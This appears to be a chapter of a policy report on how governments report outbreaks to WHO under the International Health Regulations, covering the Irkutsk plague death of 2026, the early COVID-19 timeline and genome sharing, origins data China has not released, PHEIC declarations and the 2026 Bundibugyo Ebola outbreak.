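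Those medians cover single years and can fluctuate, so the researchers also fitted a trend. An outbreak's chance of being discovered at any given point rose by about 7% a year, and its chance of becoming public rose by about 6%. The Western Pacific, which includes China, was the only WHO region where discovery clearly became faster, and the eastern Mediterranean was the only one where public reporting clearly did.

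The figures are encouraging, but they cannot show that the 2005 rules caused the improvement. Those rules took effect only in 2007, near the end of the period, while the internet spread throughout it. The data are also a limited guide to how governments behave, because WHO's notices cover only outbreaks that became known. An outbreak that officials successfully hid is missing from the average, and a three-month delay is counted only if someone later worked out when the outbreak began. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) extended the series to 2014 using the same kind of notices, so their work has the same weakness.

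Public health specialists have proposed a target called 7-1-7: detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the responsible health authority within one more, and complete the first response within another seven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target* (Bochner and colleagues, 2023) individually assesses 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials met the detection target in 54% of them, the notification target in 71% and all three targets in 27%.

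In this study, "notification" means telling the domestic authorities, and the health ministries chose to take part, so the results don't show what a reluctant government would tell WHO. They do suggest that most of the delay in ordinary outbreaks has little to do with secrecy. For example, doctors miss the first cases or a laboratory takes too long. Such delays can look like concealment from the outside, which is one reason WHO's first question to a government has to be neutral.

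### Two requests that got answers

In November 2023 Chinese hospitals filled with children who had pneumonia. At a press conference on 13 November, China's health officials had described a rise in respiratory disease and attributed it to known germs and the end of COVID-19 restrictions. About a week later ProMED passed on a Taiwanese television report of "undiagnosed pneumonia" and overwhelmed hospitals, according to the brief *Increase in respiratory disease among children in mainland China*. On 22 November WHO (2023) announced that it had officially asked China for detailed information. China's answer, published the next day, was that doctors had found no unusual or new pathogen, according to The Quint's *No Unusual Virus Behind Surge in Cases*.

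By making its request public, WHO told other governments that a question was open and made a slow reply embarrassing. China also had a reassuring answer to give, because the surge came from known infections, including mycoplasma, a common bacterium that causes pneumonia in children.

The Russian rumours of spring 2025 ended in a similar way. WHO asked Russia about the patients coughing up blood, and its representative in the country then told the news agency TASS that laboratories had confirmed mycoplasma in the five reported cases in and around Moscow. China Daily (2025) reported that he praised Russia's surveillance. WHO worked on this with Rospotrebnadzor, Russia's federal consumer protection and public health service. Eighteen months later WHO had to ask about a death in one of the agency's laboratories.

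### Irkutsk, October 2026

Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia, entered a hospital in the nearby town of Shelekhov with severe pneumonia on 29 September 2026 and died on the night of 1 to 2 October. Media reports that day suggested pneumonic plague, the form that infects the lungs and can spread between people through the air, and alleged a laboratory accident. *В Роспотребнадзоре заявили об отсутствии чумы в городах Иркутской области* (2026), published in the Russian government's own newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported that the preliminary cause of death had been plague and that people had suspected a broken test tube.

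WHO learned of the death from the media on 2 October and wrote to Moscow the next day. Russia replied on 6 October. Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO chief urges transparency amid Russia plague reports* compared this three-day delay with the 24-hour limit in the IHR. Within that limit, a government must both acknowledge WHO's request and send the information it has. Russia evidently had some, because Rospotrebnadzor told the Russian public on 4 October that Shipilova had died of pneumonia of unknown cause. The agency is also Russia's National IHR Focal Point, so it could have sent that statement to WHO the same day.

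Russia's reply to WHO confirmed the death but not its cause. According to WHO's notice of 10 October, *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), Russia said it had registered no recent plague case in the region and no safety incident in the laboratory. It said that Shipilova and her contacts had tested negative for all the dangerous pathogens tested for, and that none of the contacts had developed symptoms. It also said that the hospital had gone into quarantine and that there were no further cases of severe pneumonia linked to hers. Officials added publicly that she had been properly vaccinated and that nearly 5,000 samples were clear. The regional governor, Igor Kobzev, said, "It was a test, but we passed it in worthy fashion" (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete*, 2026).

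After the first reply, WHO asked what had caused the pneumonia, which pathogen had prompted the quarantine, which laboratory tests Russia had run, and whether a second employee had pneumonia of unknown cause, as media had reported. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, said WHO was aware that Russian officials had met on 2 October because they suspected a dangerous infection in someone living in the region, according to *DSÖ, Rusya'daki zatürre vakasıyla ilgili bilgi eksikliği nedeniyle kapsamlı risk değerlendirmesi yapamıyor* (Arslan, 2026), a report by Turkey's state news agency. Governments must always take pneumonic plague through the decision instrument. If officials suspected it that day, they should have been working through the four questions before WHO wrote to them.

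Russia denied the second illness. Rospotrebnadzor called the reports fake on 8 October, and President Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said most media coverage of the affair was false. Some of it was muddled. *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (Patnaik, 2026), a newsletter that follows WHO closely, reported two deaths, while WHO recorded one.

Russian state media also misreported WHO's risk assessment. On 7 October, RIA Novosti claimed in the headline of *ВОЗ заявила об отсутствии рисков из-за случая пневмонии в Иркутской области* (2026) that WHO had declared there was no risk. WHO had in fact provisionally rated the risk as moderate to low for the Irkutsk region, low for Russia and very low for Europe. That same day, WHO officials said they did not have enough information for a full risk assessment, according to ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died*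 (2026), but Russians who relied on RIA Novosti would not have known this.

Critics of Russia's account start with information that was withdrawn or qualified. *Second Irkutsk plague case* (Gounder, 2026) lists examples. The national channel REN TV deleted five posts about plague in the region. The head of neighbouring Buryatia said that a woman had died of plague and later added "possibly". The daily Kommersant removed an item on American monitoring of the case after 25 minutes. Rospotrebnadzor has not said who the 5,000 samples came from or what laboratories tested them for, so outsiders cannot tell what the negative results rule out.

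Other details also cast doubt on Russia's account. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026), written for the health news site Healthbeat, cites scientific records that list a D.N. Shipilova from the institute as co-author of research on the plague bacterium earlier in 2026. Russia also quarantined about 200 contacts, a large response to a pneumonia that it described as posing no danger to others.

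In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and no outsider could inspect the site. Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted the cause 13 years later. PBS News' *How Moscow’s secrecy about a suspected plague case follows a Soviet-era pattern* (2026) links the Irkutsk case to this history. A record of lying is a reason to check a government's statements, but it is weak evidence of what killed one particular woman.

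Some evidence fits Russia's account, or at least does not fit an accident well. Svetlana Shipilova, the dead woman's mother and a health worker, firmly denied that her daughter had a laboratory accident, although she also accused the authorities of abandoning her. In *The Plague That Never Wasn’t* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen took this denial seriously and concluded that very little about the case could be checked. Experts who spoke to Radio Svoboda, a broadcaster that the Kremlin regards as hostile, also thought the story of the broken test tube was unlikely (*Версия с разбитой пробиркой маловероятна*).

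Nahid Bhadelia, who directs an infectious disease centre at Boston University, told Gounder that no explanation had more evidence than the others. She thought that "pneumonia of unknown etiology" hurt Russia more than blaming a careless worker would have. Gounder also warns against trusting unverified claims, citing American intelligence before the Iraq war, which relied on an unvetted defector and came to believe in weapons that did not exist.

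Pneumonia without a known cause is also common. When Jain and colleagues (2015) tested more than 2,000 American adults in hospital with pneumonia, they found a pathogen in only 38%. That makes Russia's diagnosis less strange than it sounded, but it does not rule plague in or out, because a laboratory that specialises in plague can test for that one bacterium far more easily than it can find an unknown cause. Symptoms of pneumonic plague usually appear within a few days, so if some 200 contacts did stay well for a week, nothing was spreading, whatever killed Shipilova. WHO also found no evidence of continuing transmission, but it said this finding relied on what the Focal Point had told it, and it called the missing diagnosis a key uncertainty.

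The IHR gave WHO little further help. Judy Twigg, a specialist on Russia, argues in Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (2026) that no international agreement obliges a country to report an infection that someone caught in a laboratory, and that there is no global register of high-security laboratories. The IHR do cover events of any origin, but only those that may become an international emergency. A government that insists nothing has spread can argue that a single death falls below that threshold. Twigg also thinks Russia has a particular reason to admit nothing, because it has spent four years accusing Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories.

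She points to a weakness in the arrangement. Rospotrebnadzor, which the Wilson Center says has been WHO's counterpart in Russia since 2007, owns the Irkutsk institute. WHO therefore had to ask Rospotrebnadzor whether the laboratory had leaked, and Rospotrebnadzor would have to answer for any leak. The IHR let each state choose its Focal Point and do not require it to be independent of the places it may have to report on. This does not matter for most outbreaks, which start in farms, markets and clinics, but it matters a great deal when the suspected source is a state institution.

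WHO had also become weaker. As it prepared to lose American funding, it merged 76 headquarters departments into 34 and began to cut staff, including, Twigg writes, the kind who handle verification requests. Ties between American and Russian scientists had fallen apart after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Paul Keim, an American plague researcher who calls the institute's director a friend. In 2003, contacts between scientists had helped laboratories pool their findings within days.

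Other governments also acted outside WHO. China and Mongolia asked Rospotrebnadzor directly for more information, the European Union put the case before its health security committee, and President Trump said he would call Putin, according to Meduza's *The world is talking about a possible plague outbreak in Russia* (2026). On 7 October, nine months after announcing that it had left WHO, the United States reminded Moscow of its duties under the IHR in a classified diplomatic protest. Some American political figures were calling for sweeping travel restrictions, Raufoglu reported in *US Monitors Suspected Plague Case In Russia*, and Moscow could take a question from Washington as part of that campaign. Whatever Russia told these governments in private, WHO still had no diagnosis on 10 October.

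An outside laboratory could probably determine whether Shipilova had plague if it received samples from her body. WHO has offered technical support, which Russia can decline under the IHR.

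## The first weeks of SARS-CoV-2 data, and what is still missing

By December 2019 the revised IHR had been in force for twelve years, and Chinese laboratories could sequence a new virus's genome within days. When an unknown pneumonia appeared in Wuhan, a city of 11 million people in central China, scientists found the cause far faster than anyone had for SARS. Other countries got the genome about two weeks after a Chinese laboratory had most of it, and they had to wait even longer for reliable information on how many people were infected and whether the virus was spreading between people.

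Most of the dates come from two investigations. *China Confronts COVID-19* (Kang, 2021) collects Associated Press reports from 2020 that draw on leaked Chinese documents, recordings of internal WHO meetings and dozens of interviews. Many of its sources are anonymous. *COVID-19* (2021) is the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's Director-General set up at the request of member states. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, led the panel. It had better access to WHO than Kang did, but it could not compel any government to hand over documents.

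### How WHO found out

The first known patients fell ill in early December. Wuhan's disease control centre later counted 174 people whose symptoms had begun that month, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). But at the time, doctors saw only scattered cases of pneumonia that did not respond to treatment. On 27 December one hospital reported several of these cases to its district disease control centre. That date comes from a 2020 Chinese government white paper, whose timeline appears in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*.

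On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin linked to the Huanan Seafood Market, and the notices leaked onto social media. That evening Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, told former classmates in a private chat that his hospital had patients with SARS. On 2 January national television reported that eight doctors had been punished for spreading rumours, which frightened medical staff across the city. The police reprimanded Li on 3 January, and he died of COVID-19 in February.

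The Independent Panel traced three routes by which WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December. Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed WHO to ask about them. The email list ProMED published a machine translation of a Chinese business story about one of the notices, and WHO's scanning platform picked it up. WHO's office in Beijing noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission that described 27 cases. All three routes began with the notices or the bulletin, and none was a notification from China's National IHR Focal Point.

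Taiwanese officials later argued that their email had warned of spread between people, because it mentioned that patients were in isolation. WHO replied that the email had only asked for information. Since Taiwan is outside WHO, it could not press the point at a WHO meeting.

WHO's regional office asked Beijing for more information on 1 January. On 3 January Chinese health officials told WHO's Beijing office about 44 cases and no deaths. Kang counts from the first request, which would make the answer late under the 24-hour rule. The panel's chronology puts the formal request for verification on 3 January, in which case China answered the same day. China had a weaker defence on notification. Officials in Beijing were worried enough about the outbreak to send a team to Wuhan on 31 December, and a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause easily produces the two yes answers on the decision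 instrument that require notification. If they finished their assessment on 31 December, the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO passed on 1 January.

WHO posted about the cluster on Twitter on 4 January. The next day it alerted all governments through its confidential system and published a notice. The 2005 provision for unofficial reports therefore worked, since WHO did not have to wait for Beijing to come forward. Hong Kong and Taiwan had acted even sooner, with both announcing by 1 January that they would screen incoming travellers, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021).

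### Who had the genome, and when

Several Chinese laboratories worked on the virus at once, and most of them had its full sequence before the world did.

| Laboratory | Had the sequence by | First release outside official circles |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Medicals, a private company | 27 December (most of the genome) | Shared with Wuhan officials and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences |
| Institute of Pathogen Biology, part of that academy | 28 December (almost complete) | 12 January |
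| Wuhan Institute of Virology | 2 January | 12 January |
| Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) | 3 January | 12 January |
| Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory, Shanghai | 5 January | 11 January |

On 3 January China's National Health Commission confidentially ordered laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to designated institutes, and to publish nothing about it without permission. The commission later said it wanted to keep the work safe and have four laboratories check the result. Both aims are reasonable. A senior Chinese scientist had blamed the wrong germ during SARS, and some scientists told Kang that a wait of this length was justified. But by 5 January three state laboratories had full sequences, and the commission still released nothing.

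Rivalry between scientists probably added to the delay. China CDC promoted staff partly for publishing in prestigious journals, and people inside the system told Kang that its researchers wanted to publish first. The researchers also refused to accept the Wuhan institute's sequence until they had checked it. In 2003 WHO had persuaded competing laboratories to share unpublished results on a daily call, but no one arranged anything similar in the first days of January 2020.

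Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center, told the commission on 5 January that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the air. He also sent his sequence to GenBank, a public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health, where it was pending review. On 8 January The Wall Street Journal reported that scientists had found a new coronavirus. Chinese state media confirmed this the next day but did not publish the sequence.

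On the morning of 11 January Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney who worked with Zhang, phoned him and asked to publish the sequence. Zhang, who was on a plane in Shanghai waiting to take off, later told Time magazine that he asked for a minute to think and then agreed. Holmes and a colleague in Edinburgh put the sequence on virological.org, a discussion site for virus researchers, within about an hour. The next day the health authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory, and the three state laboratories published their own sequences on the GISAID database.

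Laboratories abroad used the data at once. WHO published instructions for a test on 13 January, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine the same day. Since 9 January, the virologist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee in Thailand had held a partial sequence from a traveller who had arrived from Wuhan with a fever. She could not show that it was the Wuhan virus until she compared it with Zhang's sequence, which matched exactly. Thailand then informed WHO.

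The world could have had the sequence earlier still. On 28 December 2019, GenBank received a sequence nearly identical to the one later made public, according to a letter from American health officials that a US House committee published in January 2024. Lili Ren of the Institute of Pathogen Biology had submitted it. GenBank's staff, who check whether submissions are technically complete, asked Ren for missing details on 31 December. She did not reply, and they deleted the entry from their queue on 16 January 2020.

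Her reason for not answering is unknown, although from 3 January the commission's order would have forbidden her to publish. If she had replied at once, the sequence might have been public about ten days sooner. An American government archive held the sequence while American officials were asking China what the disease was, but apparently nobody at the archive realised what the sequence was.

### Spread between people

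By late December, doctors in Wuhan had seen signs of spread between people. Some patients had never been to the market, and hospital staff were falling ill. The first public confirmation of spread between people came on 20 January. Local officials, national officials and WHO each contributed to the delay, and the evidence against each differs.

Wuhan reported no new cases for almost two weeks from 5 January, while the province held its two main political meetings of the year. Staff needed their supervisors' approval to send reports upwards. A patient counted as a confirmed case only after a positive test and a sequence done in Beijing. Zhou Xianwang, the mayor, later said he could release information only with authorisation from above. Kang could not establish whether Wuhan had failed to report cases or Beijing had failed to record them.

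Events in Shenzhen, about 1,000 kilometres away, make it hard to put all the blame on Wuhan. By 12 January Yuen Kwok-yung, a microbiologist from Hong Kong, had confirmed the virus in six members of one Shenzhen family. He told Caixin, a Chinese magazine, that he had informed disease control offices at every level, including Beijing. The national agency's internal count did not include his cases, and Shenzhen recorded its first case on 19 January.

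National officials changed their response after WHO announced the Thai case on 13 January. The next day Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003". According to a leaked memo, he said that clusters of cases suggested the virus might be spreading between people and that the provinces should prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January China CDC raised its emergency response to the highest level. The commission also sent provincial health officials 63 pages of instructions marked internal. Within days testing found dozens of cases across the country.

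On 15 January, Li Qun, head of China CDC's emergency centre, told state television that "the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission is low", though he was put in charge of a group preparing the emergency response the same day. Wuhan then held a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions set off for the Lunar New Year. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a prominent lung specialist, confirmed on television that the virus passed between people, and President Xi made his first public comments on the outbreak. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January.

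Ray Yip, who founded the US disease control agency's office in China, told Kang that a six-day delay was not unreasonable, because officials were already acting in private. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that a premature alarm damages the credibility officials need for the next one. These arguments partly excuse the silence, but they do not excuse Li for telling people that the danger was small while his own agency was preparing for a large one.

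Zhang's decision to publish also seems to have hastened the change. His sequence allowed Thailand to identify its case, and the Thai case prompted Beijing to look for others. A sample or sequence in a foreign laboratory gave China's leaders information they had not received through their own reporting chain.

WHO was faster than China but also hesitant. On 14 January Maria Van Kerkhove, who led WHO's outbreak investigation unit, told reporters that limited spread between people was certainly possible. Hours later WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it. WHO's regional office reported limited spread on 19 January. Two days later WHO announced that at least some spread was now very clear, an announcement Channels TV (2021) listed among the key moments of WHO's response. The Director-General declared a PHEIC on 30 January, after the expert committee had split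 the week before.

The Independent Panel credited WHO with alerting countries quickly but thought it should have gone further. The panel said WHO could have told governments to assume that people were infecting each other until evidence showed otherwise, given how respiratory viruses usually behave. It blamed much of this caution on the IHR, whose confidentiality and verification steps make WHO slower than the outbreak reports already circulating online.

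### What WHO's praise was for

WHO praised China's openness throughout January, but the recordings obtained by Kang suggest its officials did so mainly to get more information from the government. In private they complained that they had no breakdown of patients by age or sex, and no graph of cases over time. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, told colleagues that Beijing was giving WHO information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. He also refused to let China approve information before WHO sent it to other countries.

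Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, wanted to press China harder. He reminded colleagues that WHO had publicly criticised Tanzania the previous September for withholding details about a suspected Ebola outbreak, and argued for consistency. Other experts told Kang that a confrontation could have ended WHO's access to China altogether. The gentle approach brought some results. China supplied a fuller list of cases on 16 January and let a small WHO team into Wuhan on 20 and 21 January. The team learned that more than a dozen doctors and nurses were ill, but still lacked data on how the cases were connected.

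The Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) reported that the Director-General thanked China warmly after visiting Beijing and kept quiet about his staff's complaints. By May, President Trump was accusing WHO of helping China hide the outbreak. Recordings of WHO's internal meetings contradict that charge, but its public praise of China had made the charge easier to believe.

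### China's account

The Chinese government disputes that it delayed, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, called accusations of secrecy unfair. Its 2020 white paper presents an unbroken series of disclosures: the Wuhan bulletin of 31 December, regular updates to WHO from 3 January, and the genome, which it passed to WHO on 12 January. These disclosures did happen, but the list omits the order of 3 January and gives an incomplete picture of the genome's release, because the government's version came out a day after Zhang's.

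A second white paper, which the State Council Information Office published in April 2025, defends the same record and argues that the search for the origin should move to the United States, where it suggests the virus may have been spreading before the outbreak in Wuhan. WHO's advisers reviewed studies that reported infections outside China in 2019 and found that independent laboratories had not confirmed them.

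China has a stronger case when it points to how other governments responded to the warnings they got. The panel called February 2020 a lost month, in which most countries waited to see how serious the disease would become. In January 2021 it had already found that China and WHO could have acted faster on the early signs, and that every country where the virus was probably spreading should have begun containment at once (TheJournal.ie, 2021).

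### Calls between the American and Chinese agencies

The United States also had direct contact with China. Robert Redfield, the director of the US CDC, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, Gao Fu, on 3 January, two days before WHO alerted all governments. China's white paper also records the call, dating it 4 January, Beijing time. The two men spoke again within days, and Redfield offered in writing to send specialists.

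Redfield later told Vanity Fair that, in their calls, Gao first said the disease was confined to people exposed at the market and did not pass between people. Redfield said he noticed that some patients belonged to the same families and urged Gao to test more widely. Gao later called back in tears, he said, because many of the cases had nothing to do with the market. This is one side's recollection, published after relations had collapsed, but it fits what Chinese experts were saying publicly in early January.

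The calls gave Washington an early alert and a chance to ask questions, but no samples, detailed patient data or access to Wuhan. American health officials issued a travel notice on 6 January and an alert to doctors on 8 January, though WHO's notice of 5 January would have justified both. China did not take up the offer of specialists. Americans did not take part in an official investigation in China until 16 February, when they joined a team of 25 Chinese and foreign experts that WHO and China ran jointly. Beijing could accept American scientists more easily when they came under WHO's name.

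Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US CDC had also reduced its Beijing staff from about 47 people to about 14 since early 2017. One of the lost posts belonged to Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who worked inside China CDC, training its outbreak investigators, until July 2019. The US CDC denied that the cuts had hampered its response.

People who knew the post told Reuters that she could have given an early warning. That is plausible for the last days of December, when her trainees might have been among the first people sent to Wuhan. It is less likely for the following weeks, when a foreign colleague would have had to know more than many of China CDC's own staff. The agency kept its raised emergency level secret from many of them, and one of its laboratory technicians learned about the new virus from The Wall Street Journal.

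### What earlier action might have changed

According to Chinese data compiled afterwards, infections grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 January, when the first government laboratory had the genome, and 30 January, doubling about every four days. At this rate an outbreak more than triples in a week, so stopping it a week earlier would leave roughly a third as many cases.

Kang cites an estimate that earlier public measures could have cut cases by up to two thirds. This matches the one-week estimate from Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), who used data on people's movements to model the epidemic in mainland China up to the end of February. They estimated that introducing China's measures one week earlier would have prevented 66% of cases, two weeks earlier 86%, and three weeks earlier 95%.

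These figures depend on the strong assumption that the whole package of measures, including travel bans, isolation of patients and limits on contact, would have been introduced earlier and worked as well as it did in late January. Three weeks before the lockdown, Wuhan had 44 known cases and no recorded deaths, and no government would plausibly have shut a city of 11 million on that evidence. Officials could have said honestly that the disease might pass between people, but this would have changed behaviour less than the full package. The 66% is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a warning one week earlier could have achieved in China.

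The model also does not cover what other governments would have done. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated that starting March's distancing measures a week sooner in the United States would have prevented roughly half of the deaths there up to early May. The country took those measures more than a month after the public alarm. The panel concluded that the criteria for a PHEIC had probably been met by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. Clark doubted that declaring it earlier would have changed much, given how little countries did afterwards. She told reporters that "we might still have ended up in the same place", according to Medical Xpress (2021).

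The estimates suggest that earlier data would have helped places that were ready to use them, such as Taiwan and Thailand, but that a lack of information from China in January was not the main problem for countries that waited until March to act.

### GISAID and the market samples

China's state laboratories published the genome on GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data. This private initiative opened its database in 2008, after several countries with bird flu had complained that foreign scientists were using their viruses without credit. Unlike GenBank, which anyone can search anonymously and use, GISAID requires users to register under their own names and agree to terms. They must credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the samples, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the data to unregistered people. The laboratories keep their rights in the data.

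These conditions address one objection to sharing a sequence, that the sender loses control of it, and they seem to have helped persuade laboratories to contribute. By April 2025 GISAID held more than 15 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes. But the same conditions give the database's managers and contributors power over who sees the data, as scientists found in March 2023.

Between January and March 2020, Chinese teams took 923 swabs and other environmental samples in and around the Huanan market, and 73 contained the virus. They also tested samples from 457 animals and found it in none. The researchers reported these results in a preprint in 2022 but did not publish the genetic data behind them. In early March 2023, Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, came across some of the data on GISAID. She and colleagues in several countries downloaded the files and contacted the Chinese researchers.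 Soon afterwards, the files became inaccessible.

WHO heard of this on 12 March and arranged a call between the two groups that day. According to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* (2023), China CDC had apparently restricted access to update the files. GISAID briefly suspended the foreign scientists' accounts, accusing them of breaking its terms. The Chinese team released the data more fully when Nature published its paper that April, more than three years after collecting the first samples.

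Some of the swabs that tested positive for SARS-CoV-2 also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, and from other wild species. This shows that susceptible animals were at the market shortly before the city closed it on 1 January 2020. It does not show that they were infected, since an infected trader could have contaminated the same stall, and the Chinese team had not tested any raccoon dogs. The evidence could have guided the search in early 2020, when investigators might still have traced the animals to their farms.

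### What China has still not shared

In late 2003 and 2004, Chinese scientists tracing the animal source of SARS found the virus in 14 of 18 animals at a market in Guangdong, and they tested 1,107 samples from farms in 12 provinces that supplied the market. No comparable study of the farms that supplied the Huanan market has appeared. An Associated Press investigation, summarised in ABC News' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins*, found that in the first weeks of the outbreak China froze meaningful work on tracing the origins of SARS-CoV-2, amid political and scientific infighting.

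In 2021, WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a panel of 27 experts. In its June 2025 report, SAGO found that the published evidence best supports a jump from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. It found no evidence favouring deliberate manipulation of the virus. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the records needed to investigate one.

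The missing material falls under several heads:

- **Early patients.** Scientists uploaded 508 sequences from patients in January and February 2020 to a Chinese national database. WHO asked for access and has not received it. These sequences could help test an analysis suggesting that the virus entered people more than once.
- **Animals.** China has not given precise numbers, species and sources for the animals sold at the Huanan market, or results from the farms that supplied them.
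- **Laboratories.** WHO asked for staff health records, safety audits and records of coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre. China refused, and proposed similar investigations in other countries' laboratories.

Governments that publicly demanded openness from China also kept evidence secret. WHO asked the United States and Germany for the material behind intelligence assessments that considered a laboratory leak, but SAGO had received none of it by the time it reported. Germany said its own work was unfinished. Only China, however, had the records of the first patients.

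Political disagreement also affected SAGO, although its members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Its Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked to have their names left off the report, and a Brazilian member resigned two weeks before publication.

When it released the report, WHO (2025) again asked China to share the patient sequences, market records and laboratory information. In April 2026 WHO announced that it had chosen 24 experts for SAGO's second term, until 2028 (*Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group*, 2026). SAGO still has only an advisory role, so it can only ask governments for data and report refusals.

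## The public alarm and the price of reporting

WHO's experts first met to consider a public alarm over COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, and the Director-General raised it eight days later. The design of the alarm under the IHR caused part of this delay. Committees have also held back because other governments tend to respond to an alarm by closing their borders to the affected country's people and goods, whatever WHO advises. Governments know this when they decide whether to report an outbreak.

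### How the Director-General declares an emergency

The IHR define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General can therefore declare one before many countries have cases.

After consulting the affected governments, the Director-General normally calls an Emergency Committee of outside specialists, picked from a standing roster to suit the disease. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state, and that state can present its case to the committee. The committee advises on whether the event is a PHEIC and how countries should respond.

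The Director-General must consider this advice but can decide against it. In July 2022 Tedros declared a PHEIC over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although nine members of the committee opposed a declaration and six favoured one.

The declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which are not binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) lists the recommendations for this year's Ebola epidemic in central Africa, which differ according to each country's risk. WHO asked the two countries with cases to report new ones daily, trace patients' contacts and screen departing travellers. It asked their neighbours to investigate any cluster of unexplained deaths within 24 hours, and all other countries mainly to inform travellers and be ready to recognise a case. It did not recommend suspending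 flights or refusing entry, and it asked any state that took such measures to report them.

A declaration has few legal effects. It allows WHO to pass on what a government told it in confidence, and since 2025 it has required WHO to help countries obtain vaccines and medicines. Its main effect is to get the attention of ministers and donors.

### January 2020 and the missing middle level

The COVID-19 committee split almost evenly on 22 January 2020. Tedros asked the members to continue the next day, but they split again, and he did not declare a PHEIC. According to WHO's statement on the meeting, several members thought it was too early to declare one because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. By 30 January there were more than 7,800 cases in 19 countries, and the committee agreed to a declaration.

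The members who said no in the first week all considered the situation urgent and wanted to meet again within days. But the IHR allowed them only two answers, and a distant health ministry could easily take "not an emergency" as a reason to wait. A useful message on 23 January would have told hospitals to get ready to test travellers. WHO did give some advice of this kind, but it had no formal level of alarm to attach to it.

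*Updating the International Health Regulations* (Patel and George, 2021) lists the on-or-off declaration as one of three failings behind the late alarm, along with countries' weak surveillance and the vague decision instrument. The COVID-19 committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. In 2021 a committee reviewing the IHR proposed a separate notice for events that fall short of a PHEIC. Some governments wanted an "early action alert" while negotiating the 2024 amendments, but the others rejected it.

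There is a reasonable case against an amber alert. Governments that close their borders at a red alert would probably do the same at an amber one, so more countries would face closures over smaller outbreaks. Clark doubted that an earlier declaration in 2020 would have changed much, and a milder alarm would have been even easier to ignore.

Instead, governments added a level at the top, the pandemic emergency. The Director-General declares it by the same procedure as a PHEIC, and can do so as soon as there is a high risk that a disease will overwhelm several countries.

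The new level would not have settled the committee's disagreement on 22 January, which was about whether to declare the lower one. It might have helped in the weeks that followed. On 11 March 2020 Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the IHR, and many governments that had done little since January introduced strict measures within days. The Director-General can now formally give that second signal. However, eleven governments rejected the amendments that created the level, so it is unclear what a declaration would mean for them.

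### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

The new system had its first serious test in May 2026, when doctors found Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). It is a rarer relative of the virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks, and it has no approved vaccine or treatment.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The outbreak begins, judging by later genetic sequencing |
| 24 April | The first patient now known, a health worker, falls ill |
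| 5 May | WHO hears of an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province |
| 8 May | Officials issue an alert |
| 14 May | The national laboratory finds an ebolavirus in 8 of 13 samples |
| 15 May | The laboratory identifies Bundibugyo virus; the DRC declares an outbreak and Uganda confirms a case from across the border |
| 17 May | Tedros declares a PHEIC |
| 19 May | The Emergency Committee meets and agrees |
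| 22 May | WHO issues temporary recommendations |

Most of these dates come from *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026), which compiled them from public reports and counted 20 days between the first known symptoms and the first positive test. The real gap was much longer. In August, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, WHO's regional director for Africa, said that sequencing put the start of the outbreak in February and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026).

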